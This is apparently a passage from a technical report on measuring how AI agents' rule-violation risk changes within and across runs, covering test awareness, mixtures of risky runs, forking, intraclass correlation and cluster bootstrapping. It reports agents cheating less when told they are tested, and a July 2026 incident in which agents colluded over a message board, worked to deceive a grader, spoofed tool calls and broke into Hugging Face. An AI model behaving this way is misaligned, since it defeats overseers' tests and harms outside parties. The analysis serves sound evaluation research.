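Even a very large test may not predict an agent's behaviour in use if the agent can tell testing from use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change what the model does, but an evaluator can't rule that out.

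A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In an environment that gave the model an opportunity to cheat, adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one environment, and peralice calls the results tentative.

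If an agent were five times less likely to break a rule in tests than in use, 100,000 test steps without a violation would put the upper bound on its hazard in use at 0.015% per step instead of 0.003%. Over 1,000 steps, the upper bound on the chance of at least one violation would be 14% instead of 3%. Nobody can calculate this factor from the test itself, because it depends on what the agent does when it doesn't suspect a test.

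Removing the runs in which an agent mentions a test won't solve the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's tests but mentioned its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has therefore also looked inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Mythos 5.2. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether those choices became safer or less safe, or by how much.

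An agent may follow the rules only because it suspects a test, so a test without violations is weaker evidence than it looks. A violation is harder to dismiss, even if the agent suspected a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often justified attacking people by reasoning, without good grounds, that they were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model believes it is in a simulation, since it could also mistake real people for simulated ones.

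Awareness of being tested could also distort how the measured hazard changes during a run if agents grow more suspicious over time. Suppose the hazard in real use doubles from 0.1% early in a run to 0.2% late in it. In a test, 20% of agents have realised early on that they are being tested, 80% have realised it later, and those agents never break the rule. The measured hazard would fall from 0.08% to 0.04%. More runs of the same test would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

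## Differences between steps, tasks and runs

Runs can differ in ways the log doesn't show, such as whether the agent suspects it is being tested. Steps, tasks and runs also differ in many other ways, so an average over all of them can rise or fall because the mix changes, even if no agent becomes more or less likely to break a rule in any given situation.

### Kinds of step

Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance of breaking a rule at a routine step, such as reading a public file, and a 1% chance at a sensitive step, which involves passwords or an outside system. If 10% of early steps are sensitive, the average hazard is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or 0.109%. If 40% of late steps are sensitive, the average rises 3.7-fold to 0.406%, although the risk at each kind of step hasn't changed.

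A change in the mix of steps can also hide escalation. If sensitive steps fall from 40% of all steps to 10% while the hazard doubles for both sensitive and other steps, the average hazard per step falls from 0.406% to 0.218%.

An analyst can deal with this by stratifying, or estimating a separate hazard for each kind of step. The analyst can then combine these hazards into a single figure for each part of the run, using the same mix of steps each time. If 25% of steps are sensitive, the combined hazard in the first example is 0.26% both early and late, while in the second it rises from 0.26% to 0.52%.

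The result depends on how the analyst defines the categories. Early sensitive steps might be harmless look-ups of a username and later ones changes to a live database, so the category's hazard would rise because its mix of steps changed. As with opportunities, the agent may also have caused some of the sensitive steps itself, so it is safer to sort steps by what the task required at that point than by what the agent did. Stratifying also leaves fewer violations in each category. If the hazard among routine steps were 0.01%, detecting a doubling would take about 700,000 routine steps.

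### Stakes

Violations differ in how much harm they do. Suppose the hazard stays at 0.2% per step throughout a run, but the share of violations that are severe rises from 5% to 20%. The chance of a severe violation then rises fourfold, from 0.01% to 0.04% per step, while a chart of all violations stays flat.

OpenAI found a similar pattern after an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents working on separate tasks had exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages. OpenAI then reviewed part of the training of the main model involved and found that the rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more significant cases, such as sharing data that other agents weren't meant to have, had risen sharply. This change happened over the course of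 training, so it doesn't show that severity rises within a run.

One response is to weight each violation by its harm. This gives the expected harm per step instead of a probability, and its trend depends on the weights. The table applies three different weights to the example above, with a minor violation always counting as 1.

| Weight of a severe violation | Harm per 100 steps, early to late | Rise |
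|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 to 0.20 | None |
| 10 | 0.29 to 0.56 | 1.9-fold |
| 100 | 1.19 to 4.16 | 3.5-fold |

People will disagree about how to set these weights. A company might consider a leak of ten email addresses minor, but the owners of the addresses might not. A developer that sets the weights after seeing the results can also choose the ones that give the most reassuring trend. In its own review, OpenAI decided which communications were significant. If developers define the levels of harm in advance and publish a separate count for each, readers can apply their own weights.

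Heavy weights also make an estimate less precise. If 10 of 200 violations are severe and each counts 100 times as much as a minor one, the weighted total is about as precise as a count of 14 ordinary violations. Counting severe violations separately still leaves a shortage of data. By the formula in the previous section, detecting the fourfold rise would take about 20 severe violations, or about 80,000 steps.

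### Tasks that no model has solved

ExploitGym, the evaluation in the Hugging Face incident, asks agents to develop working attacks on software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. These 198 tasks were 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Bouke derives the ratio of 47, mentioned earlier, from these figures. If the agents discussed D tasks, 0.93 × D of them were among the 198 that no model had solved, and 0.07 × D were among the other 700. The share of tasks discussed was therefore higher in the first group by a factor of

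(0.93 × D / 198) / (0.07 × D / 700) = 47.

D cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require the number of tasks the agents discussed, but it assumes that both percentages refer to the same 898 tasks. Since OpenAI rounded the 93%, the true ratio could be from about 44 to 51.

The ratio of 47 counts tasks, so a task that one agent mentioned once has the same weight as a task that hundreds of agents discussed. It also doesn't account for how long the agents worked. OpenAI reports that its models rarely gave up, so an agent with an unsolvable task may have kept working until its budget ran out, while other agents could stop once they had an answer. If agents spent ten times as many steps on each never-solved task as on each other task, and discussed only a small share of the tasks, the ratio per step would be about 4.7. For this reason, Bouke doesn't treat the 47 as a ratio of hazards.

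A task that no model has solved may still be possible. ExploitGym's creators have said that a fraction of the tasks may be impossible, but the rest of the 198 may just be very hard. The grouping also depends partly on what the agents did. If messages on the board had helped an agent solve a task, that task would presumably have moved to the solved group and lowered the ratio.

Even so, a gap of this size could easily distort an average over tasks, especially late in a run, when the easy tasks have finished. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. Bouke reads OpenAI's chart as showing that participation rose from about zero at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort to about 7% at the highest. A constant hazard would also make participation rise with longer runs. We can't tell from the chart whether participation rose faster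 than a constant hazard would predict, because the settings are named but not quantified.

In Xu and Wu's office runs, by contrast, agents used no forbidden tool at either low or maximal effort, though they probed the rules more often at maximal effort. Bouke suggests that the two results are compatible because the office system blocked forbidden tools, whereas OpenAI's agents had unsolvable tasks and an unblocked way to break the rules.

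Tasks can differ in risk even when they look alike. In another part of their study, Tian and colleagues sent the same request ten times, each time in a new session so that one attempt couldn't influence the next. If every request has a 5% chance of a violation, at least one violation is more likely than not by the 14th request. But the average could also be 5% because 10% of the items have a 50% chance of a violation and the rest have none. The agent will then break the rule on at most 10% of the items, however often someone repeats the requests.

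Their results suggest that items differed in risk. The most affected model, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, broke the rule on 53% of single requests after a correct precedent. If every item had carried that risk, ten requests would have produced at least one violation more than 99.9% of the time. In the repeated test, the most affected model broke the rule at least once on about three in four items. The agent must therefore have refused nearly every time on roughly a quarter of the items.

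Someone who kept resending refused requests would find most of the vulnerable items in the first few attempts. The hazard would then fall, as if the agent had become more cautious, because the remaining items would be those on which it had rarely broken the rule.

### Runs that differ from the start

The same thing can happen with runs. Suppose the hazard per step is constant within each run, at 0.05% in 90% of runs and 1.55% in the other 10%, perhaps because the agent misread its instructions. The average is 0.2%, as in the baseline example, and the log doesn't show which runs are risky.

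| Step | Risky runs as a share of clean runs | Hazard of a first violation | Repeat-violation rate right after a first violation at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.20% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 0.13% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 0.09% | 0.7% |

The hazard falls because risky runs tend to have their first violation sooner and so leave the risk set. By step 100, the hazard is less than half its value at step 1.

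The repeat-violation rate is high because a run with a violation is probably a risky one. At step 1, the risky runs contribute 0.1 × 1.55%, or 0.155 percentage points, to the hazard of 0.2%, which is 77.5% of the violations at that step. Among all runs with a violation at step 1, the repeat-violation rate is 0.775 × 1.55% + 0.225 × 0.05%, or about 1.2%, which is six times the average hazard.

No run's risk ever changes in this data, but one analyst could wrongly conclude from it that agents become safer as they work, and another that one violation leads to more.

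If runs continue after a violation and none end early, a fixed mixture can be checked against the rate of all violations, first and repeated. In this mixture, that rate stays at 0.2% per step. If a first violation raised the risk of later ones, the rate would climb, as it did in the first section, from 0.2% to about 0.5%. A hazard that rises with elapsed steps could also make the rate climb, so a climb is evidence against a fixed mixture but doesn't identify the cause.

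Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, described how selection lowers the observed hazard in populations of people, animals and machines. If a share π(t) of the survivors belongs to one group and the rest to another, the observed hazard is

h(t) = π(t) × h₁(t) + (1 − π(t)) × h₂(t),

and the share of the riskier group shrinks over time. One of their examples is that released prisoners become less likely to reoffend as time passes. Each prisoner's risk may really be falling. But the same decline would appear if some prisoners had reformed before their release and others were incorrigible, with a constant risk in each group. Another example is a market where the price of tomatoes falls during the day because customers buy the best ones first, although each tomato stays as good as it was in the morning.

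Selection of this kind always pushes the observed hazard down. In continuous time, the observed hazard's rate of change equals the average rate of change of the individual hazards among the surviving runs, minus the variance of those hazards. In the mixture, the variance initially lowers the observed hazard by about 0.002 percentage points per step. For the observed hazard to stay level, the hazards within runs would have to rise by about that much on average, or 1% of the starting hazard per step. Fixed differences between runs can therefore hide a rise in the hazard of first violations within runs, but they can't make the observed hazard rise unless runs also drop out for other reasons, as when easy runs finish first.

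Vaupel and Yashin warn that even a randomised experiment can give misleading results. Suppose an evaluator adds a safety reminder to a random half of the runs. The reminder cuts the hazard of risky runs from 1.55% to 0.80% at every step and has no effect on the others. At step 1, the average hazard is 0.125% with the reminder and 0.2% without it. By step 100, it is 0.088% with the reminder and 0.086% without it. The reminder still nearly halves the hazard of each risky run, but the average no longer shows this because more risky runs have stayed clean with the reminder and so remain in the risk set.

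The same selection could explain why Hamilton's shape parameter, k, is below 1. A Weibull curve that matches the mixture at steps 10 and 1,000 has a k of 0.75, within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models, even though each run in the mixture has a constant hazard. This is a simple case of what Zhao proved about differences between tasks.

### When a past event is only a sign

The high repeat-violation rate in the mixture is an example of a problem economists have studied in employment. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again. This may be because unemployment damages their prospects, for instance through lost work experience, or because their prospects were worse from the start. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first explanation true state dependence and the second spurious state dependence. A policy that keeps people in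 work through a short recession has lasting benefits only if the first explanation is right. Similarly, stopping an agent's first violation makes later ones less likely only if that violation would have helped cause them.

Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn and puts it back, and a red ball means the event happens.

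| The urns | Does a past event predict another? | The equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| All are identical and never change | No | All runs have the same constant hazard |
| They differ but never change | Yes, but it isn't the cause | Some runs are risky from the start |
| They start identical, and each red draw adds more red balls | Yes, and it is the cause | Each violation makes the next more likely |
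| They start identical, and after each draw some balls are replaced at random, whatever the colour drawn | Yes, for a while, but it isn't the cause | Each run passes through easy and difficult stretches |

If an analyst pools everyone's records, past events will appear to cause later ones even when people simply have different urns. One remedy is to give each person a separate intercept in the regression, which compares people only with themselves. In Heckman's data on married women's employment, methods that poorly accounted for differences between women greatly overstated the effect of past work, though a real effect remained for women past their childbearing years. But the unmeasured differences also drifted over time, as in the last row of the table, so a fixed intercept can't remove them.

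Difficult stretches within a run could account for the 22.7-point effect in *Capable but Unreliable*, because the regression only gave each run its own intercept, which can't adjust for them. Suppose no call affects the next, but a fifth of calls come in long difficult stretches, where 60% are off-path, compared with 10% elsewhere. After an off-path call, there is a 60% chance that the agent is in a difficult stretch, so the next call has about a 40% chance of being off-path. After an on-path call, that chance is about 15%. The difference is 25 points, slightly more than the published figure.

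Off-path calls could also cluster because an unusual tool often takes several calls. *Capable but Unreliable* reports that agents retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors. However, separate intercepts tend to make such a coefficient too small when runs are short. With about 23 pairs of calls per run, it could be too low by around five points.

The paper also compared runs whose first off-path call came early with runs whose first came late. Before that call, the tools used in the early runs overlapped less with the usual ones. The paper presents this as evidence of gradual drift, but the early runs may have been different from the start. They also had less time to use the usual tools, which automatically lowers the overlap.

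### The same test at different depths

An evaluator can rule out several of these explanations by giving agents the same test situation at different points in a run, chosen in advance. If every run reaches its test, a trend cannot come from a change in the kind of step or the loss of easy runs.

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, did this with 12 models in 4,416 trials. Each agent investigated a fault in a web application and, at its second turn, read a policy with eight formatting rules. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, a request for a detailed report on the fault tested all eight rules at once. Software checked the answers by searching for the relevant text, which avoided using a judge that becomes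 less reliable as logs get longer.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5 but in 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed data also broke prohibitions more often than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. A single compliance rate for all eight rules would have hidden part of the decline.

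The number of turns may not have been the cause. In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 extra tools, or about 10,000 tokens of text. Across the trials, failures increased with the amount of text, while the number of turns had a negligible effect. Gamage tried neutral descriptions of similar length in two models and concluded that at least 62% of the effect came from the content of the original descriptions rather than their length. However, the extra tools were present for five turns in the tests at turn 5 and for nine turns in all later tests, so the first comparison, between turn 5 and the next test point, mixes the effect of depth with that of longer exposure to the tools.

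This design doesn't measure the hazard of a first violation, because some agents had already broken a rule before the test. An agent that used bullet points at turn 8 can see them in the conversation at turn 16, so the decline could come from the added text or from the agent's own earlier violations. Analysing only the runs with no violations before the test would bring back the selection problem, since the riskiest runs would be missing from the late tests.

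Gamage also acknowledges that formatting rules may not decay at the same rate as rules that protect data. The middle of each conversation was mostly repeated prompts to continue, which is unlike most real work. Even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't show how often agents meet such a situation early or late in ordinary use.

Short tasks can make the design unusable. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, a 2026 paper, each turn of delay cut the odds that a planted malicious instruction would succeed by about two thirds. But some of the tasks would normally have ended before the agent reached an instruction planted at the later positions.

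### Forking a run

To find out whether one violation causes another, an evaluator needs the comparison in Heckman's definition, an otherwise identical individual that didn't experience the event. An evaluator can't copy a worker but can copy most of an agent's state, which consists largely of text and files. *TraceGraph* (2026) describes doing this with coding agents that had got stuck. The software saved the agent's workspace and conversation, then continued from the same point in three ways: with no change, with more randomness in the model's choices, or with a note about what had gone wrong.

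An evaluator could similarly save a run just before a violation, then continue some copies with the violation in their history and others with a permitted action in its place. A difference in later violations between the two groups would be evidence that the violation itself had an effect. In the mixture, forking runs at a step 1 violation would show no difference. About 43% of each group would have a violation within the next 50 steps, because both groups contain the same proportion of risky runs. Without forking, the mixture appears to show strong escalation, because about 43% of runs with a violation at step 1 have another within the next 50 steps, whereas only 7.6% of all runs have any violation in their first 50 steps.

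Tian and colleagues used a version of this method when they edited an agent's history to replace the correct release of an earlier item with a skip. Making the same change to an ordinary earlier item had only about a fifth as much effect on how often the agent skipped the restricted item, so a general habit of repeating earlier actions can't explain most of the effect. Because the original action was correct, the experiment doesn't show what a violation would have done.

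Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) put violations in the agent's history in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. In 20 scenarios, they gave an agent either a direct request to do something harmful or a log in which the same harmful task was already under way, with an instruction to continue. The tools, target and starting state were the same. Across four model set-ups, agents given the log carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, 5 to 45 percentage points more often than agents given the direct request. The smallest difference, five points, is only one scenario out of 20. The rate on normal tasks was 0% to 5%, but those tasks didn't have a harmful goal, so the direct request is the better comparison.

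A modified Qwen model wrote the logs in that study, so the agents were continuing another model's violations. An agent might treat its own violations differently. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could pass this kind of test if it could tell a planted history from its own. Such a model could condemn the planted violations and still continue violations it had started itself.

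Researchers can avoid planted histories by running many copies of the agent from one saved state and comparing those that happen to break the rule with those that don't. The two groups are comparable because all the copies start out identical. At a hazard of 0.2%, it would take about 500 copies to get one violation, so the method suits moments of high risk, such as dead ends. If the hazard there is 20%, 100 copies would give about 20 runs with a violation and 80 without. The groups would still differ in any reasoning that came before the action, so the comparison would measure the combined effect of the reasoning and the violation.

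A violation can also change an agent's environment. A copy that has taken a password can open systems that the other copies can't, so it may commit more violations because it has more opportunities. To isolate the effect of the history, the evaluator could cancel the password but leave the theft in the conversation, although the agent might notice that the password no longer works. The results would apply only to the kinds of state where the evaluator forked the run. Forks at dead ends, for example, would show little about what follows a violation during routine work. Forking also requires an environment that the evaluator can restore, which rules out runs where the agent has already sent an email to a real customer.

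## Dependence between parallel runs

Forked copies of a run are alike by design. Runs in an ordinary evaluation are also alike because they share tasks, a model and tools, and sometimes because the agents find a way to communicate. Runs that tend to go wrong together provide less information than the same number of independent runs, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident in any trend. Communication can also change how likely each agent is to break a rule.

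### What parallel runs share

| Shared feature | How violations come to coincide |
|---|---|
| Task | Nobody can finish the task within the rules, so every attempt at it is risky |
| Model | Every copy has the same bad habit |
| Prompt | An ambiguous instruction misleads every agent that reads it |
| Tools | A tool with too many permissions gives every agent the same opportunity |
| Environment | A fault exposes a password to all agents running at the time |
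| Judge | The judge misreads a rule and repeats the error in every run |
| Communication | One agent finds a way round a rule and others copy it |

Features that the runs share, such as a prompt, add uncertainty only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond them. 1,000 runs with one prompt can give a precise violation rate for that prompt, but they can't show how the rate would differ with other prompts because they test only one wording.

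### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation measures how much runs of the same task resemble each other. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, define it as

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² is the variance between runs of the same task. If every task is equally risky, ρ is 0. If each task leads to a violation either every time or never, ρ is 1. When p is the run-level violation rate and one run of a task has had a violation, the chance that another run of that task has one is p + ρ(1 − p). For a rate of 18% and a ρ of 0.3, that is 43%.

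With n tasks and m runs of each, the variance of the average is σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm). If all the runs were independent, it would be (σ_b² + σ_w²)/(nm). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For 100 tasks with ten runs each and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The 1,000 runs therefore provide as much information as about 270 independent runs. If 18% of the 1,000 runs contain a violation, the 95% confidence interval is 13.4% to 22.6%, whereas treating the runs as independent would give 15.6% to 20.4%.

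Running each task 100 times instead of ten would only raise the effective number of runs from 270 to 326, and more repeats could never raise it above 333. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would give an effective number of 1,000. An evaluator still needs some repeats, because one run per task isn't enough to estimate ρ.

Mustahsan and colleagues measured ρ for success, mostly with 64 runs per question. ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES, where an agent has to combine facts from several documents. They tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and GPT-5.

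GPT-4o made 3,392 attempts at the 53 easiest GAIA questions, with a ρ of 0.56, so the attempts provided only as much information as about 93 independent ones. The standard-error formula the paper recommends treats all attempts as independent and would give a margin of 1.4 percentage points. The margin in the paper's results is 8.7 points, about six times as wide, as the design effect implies.

The correlation for violations could be higher or lower, depending on how concentrated they are in particular tasks. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation. If those runs all come from 2% of the tasks, each with a 50% violation rate, ρ is about 0.49. If they come from 20% of the tasks, each with a 5% rate, ρ is only 0.04.

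A test with no violations gives no estimate of ρ. Xu and Wu's 840 office runs, which had no violations, covered 14 tasks. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the run-level violation rate would be about 0.4%. If all runs of a task always had the same outcome, the limit would be 19%, because there would be only 14 independent observations.

### The July 2026 incident

Communication linked runs on a much larger scale when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and intended them to work in isolation, but they all got software from the same internal store. On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible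 noticed signs of other agents in the store and left a message there asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks without solving it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and reject such answers. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. Instead, hundreds of them worked for days on ways to deceive the grader they expected. One agent with a large budget gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the others.

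On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next day, it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, mostly to learn how the grader worked, and about 700 took part in all. They gained access to much of Hugging Face's infrastructure and copied private data. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI reports it noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the attack the next day.

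### Why 700 participants are not 700 events

Suppose OpenAI had launched exactly 20,000 agents. The 700 that joined the attack would then be 3.5% of the total, and a calculation that treats the agents as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.25 percentage points. That margin would be too narrow, because most of the 700 relied on the same few discoveries. If no agent had found the credentials, the number that joined might have been close to zero. In a group this large, even a ρ of 0.01 gives a design effect of 201, so the 20,000 agents provide about as much information as 100 independent ones.

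The message board itself was less of an accident. OpenAI had wiped an earlier one on July 6, and by July 8 agents had created two more, the second by an agent that didn't know about the first. But these were not independent events either. OpenAI found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, which had also reinforced the habit. New agents therefore still had the habit after the wipe.

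The apparent risk also depends on which agents are counted. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of those that used the board. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. The 700 would be 3.5% of all agents launched if there were 20,000 and 0.9% if there were 80,000, but the published report gives no exact total.

The transcripts can't supply the missing denominator, because OpenAI selected most of them by searching for use of the board and others by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR charted when each agent found the board and when it joined the attack, so an analyst could roughly reconstruct the risk set for agents on the board, but agents that never found it are missing.

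The errors in the records are also connected. About 7% of the transcripts contained spoofed tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another or received a false result. Agents developed the method to fool the imagined grader and shared it on the board, so false entries spread from run to run but couldn't appear in runs that ended before agents invented it. METR found only small tests of the method but couldn't rule out subtler uses. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents were copies of that model. If the model tends to excuse some kinds of behaviour, the same bias could affect both the agents and the analysis.

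### Chance trends, shared events and influence

If runs depend on one another but later steps are no riskier, the estimated trend is correct on average but varies more than the usual formula suggests. Suppose 45 of 70 first violations fall in the second half of equally long runs. If violations were independent and the hazard were small and constant, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But suppose the 70 violations come from 14 tasks, five from each, and each task has one dangerous step that puts all five of its violations in the same half. Then nine tasks have a late danger and five have an early one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 42% of the time.

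Here, violations in runs of the same task all come at the same step. With a design effect of 3.7 for the timing, a standard test at the 5% level would still show a false trend about 31% of the time.

An event that affects all runs at once can make the hazard rise at a particular step. Suppose 1,000 runs start together and take one step a minute. At minute 40, a fault exposes a password for five minutes and raises the hazard from 0.2% to 2%. A chart by step would show a tenfold spike at steps 40 to 44, although the fault caused it, not the number of steps taken. If nobody fixed the fault, the hazard would stay high until the runs ended, which would look even more like escalation.

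Staggering the start times separates the two explanations. If the evaluator spreads the starts evenly over 1,000 minutes and a five-minute fault happens halfway through, the fault will affect different runs at different steps. The hazard will be about 0.21% at every step, but a chart by clock time will still show the spike. In the July incident, some agents had been running for more than a day when the attack began, while others started that day and joined it quickly, so the risk rose late in some runs and early in others. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them.

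Influence between agents is different because it makes a run more likely to contain a violation. It is escalation caused by other runs. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that data could be extracted, and the share then rose rapidly to over 90%. Influence can work in two ways, matching Bouke's split between attempts and successes. A tested method makes an attempt more likely to succeed, and the example of others may make an agent more willing to try. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

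It is uncertain how much of the rise came from agents wanting to join in. METR had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the peak, allowing more than one reason per agent. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the grader, 25 as following an assignment or a division of work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR did not check these labels closely. Agents could also restrain each other. One agent asked the board whether to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

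Similar behaviour alone doesn't prove that one agent influenced another, since copies of one model may have the same idea independently. The board's mailboxes show both possibilities. One agent created a personal mailbox on July 9, and another apparently invented the same thing about five hours later without having seen the first. Later, an agent looked at an existing mailbox and set up its own a few minutes afterwards, and its reasoning referred to the new convention. METR could tell these cases apart only because it had the agents' reasoning and a record of what they had read.

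### The same model among different agents

Comparing the same model in different groups can test for influence more directly. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, with rules against theft, violence and arson. Four versions of the town each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four. The ten Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed no violations in their own town, while the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions.

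This fits the idea that being around rule-breakers makes violations more likely, but it is weak evidence because one agent committed all three violations. That agent was the only offender among the 12 Claude agents in the two towns. If the town made no difference, there would still be a one-in-six chance that this agent was one of the two in the mixed town. Agents in a town also affect one another, so the comparison is between two towns rather than between individual agents. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and saw similar overall patterns, but they published figures for only one run of each and made no statistical claims.

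The largest change was in the opposite direction. Agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast broke a rule in 4.6% of their actions in the town with only Grok agents and in 0.4% in the mixed town. Living with agents that broke fewer rules may have restrained them. But all the agents in the Grok town died within four days, so the two rates may cover very different periods.

Violations in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. But the chart shows the total for the whole town, and only three of the ten agents survived to the end. The total could have levelled off because fewer agents were left, even if the survivors were as likely to break a rule as before. Two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations, so the pattern may also depend largely on what happened to those two.

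### The chance of at least one violation

An operator who runs many agents may want to know the chance that any of them breaks a rule. If each of N agents has a chance p of doing so during its run and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Without independence, Bouke notes, the chance can be anywhere from p to Np, or from p to 1 if Np is greater than 1.

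| Agents | Chance for each | At least one, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 1% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.01% | 10% |

The lowest value applies if all the agents break the rule or none do. The highest applies if violations coincide as little as possible, for instance because only one agent can take a particular password. When Np is small, the value for independent agents is close to the highest. If agents tend to break the rule together, they are more likely to finish with no violations, but when violations do occur, there are likely to be many more of them. With 100 agents at 1% each, the expected number of violations is one whatever the dependence, but under complete dependence there is a 1% chance of 100 violations.

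These formulas need a value of p measured under the conditions in which the agents will run. A value measured on isolated agents may be far too low for agents that can communicate. Bouke adds that removing communication doesn't guarantee independence, because the agents may still share a model, a hard task or a faulty environment.

Running many agents in parallel also differs from running one agent for longer. An agent with a 0.2% chance per step of escaping and a 3% chance of finishing, as in the earlier example, escapes in about 6% of runs even if it is allowed 1,000 steps. Ten such agents working independently, with 100 steps each, have a 46% chance of at least one escape. Bouke proposes testing whether sharing information adds to the risk by comparing groups of agents that can share with groups that can't, giving each group the same total budget.

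### Resampling whole tasks or batches

An analyst can allow for dependence without estimating ρ by resampling whole groups of runs, a method called the cluster bootstrap. For 100 tasks with ten runs each, it works as follows:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back after drawing it. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all ten runs of every task drawn, with all their steps, and count a task twice if it appears twice.
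3. Recalculate the quantity of interest, such as the ratio of the late hazard to the early one.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual runs would ignore the dependence between runs of the same task and make the uncertainty range too narrow. Resampling individual steps would also ignore the dependence between steps in the same run. In the example with 14 tasks, resampling whole tasks would show that the split between early and late violations could easily have been reversed. Even this range tends to be somewhat too narrow with so few tasks.

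If runs launched together share a fault or a message board, the analyst should resample whole batches. This requires several independent batches. In the July incident, agents launched on different days used the same board, so they all belong to one batch. Resampling the 700 participants would give a narrow range, but that range would not measure how often such an attack would start if OpenAI repeated the evaluation. Estimating that would require many groups of agents, each with its own software store. Even if 20 such groups produced no attack, the upper limit on the chance of an attack in the next group would still be 14%.
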